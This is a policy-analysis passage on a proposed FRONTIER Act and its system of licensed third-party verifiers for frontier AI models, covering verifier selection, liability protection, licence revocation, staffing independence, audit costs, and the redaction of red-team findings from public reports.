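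Random assignment would be harder in frontier AI, which has only a handful of developers and very few qualified auditors, but paying auditors from a common fund and repeating some of their tests would be no harder. The FRONTIER Act lets officials order further assessments to check a verifier's findings, but each developer would still choose its own verifier. Developers have a fair reason to want that choice, because they need to trust a verifier with their most valuable secrets. A regulator could instead propose the verifier and let the developer reject only one proposal.

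The bill would protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe. Supporters can argue that no small organisation could otherwise afford to take the job, since a single claim might exceed $1 billion. Victims would reply that the threat of lawsuits makes people careful. The bill keeps one strong penalty. The government must revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer ignored.

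Revoking a licence would be difficult, however, if there were only two verifiers. The time limit for every very large developer would start running when the first verifier was licensed, even if that verifier could serve only one of them. Many people with the right skills already work for the developers, which can pay them more. A ban on hiring anyone who had recently worked in the industry would protect independence but leave hardly anyone to do the tests. Barring former employees from testing their old company's models for a few years would be more practical. The bill also calls for a yearly report from the Government Accountability Office on whether there are enough verifiers and whether they are independent.

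Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies than for those just above the threshold. Assigning 20 verifiers to one developer at $400,000 each would cost $8 million a year. A developer that barely counts as very large spends about $3.3 billion a year on AI, so this would add about a quarter of 1 percent. A company that barely counts as large could spend about $333 million a year but have only $17 million in revenue, so a $2 million yearly audit would take 12 percent of its revenue.

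Developers also have good reasons to keep some findings private. A detailed report on how testers got past a filter would help attackers do the same, and a description of the security around a model's weights would help thieves. The bill lets developers remove such details from the public version of an assessment, but officials can see the full version and challenge redactions they think are too broad. Outsiders can reasonably worry that developers will also remove embarrassing findings. A regulator could require every public report to give the version tested, the number of attempts, how many succeeded and whether the developer had fixed the problem, while keeping the successful attacks secret.
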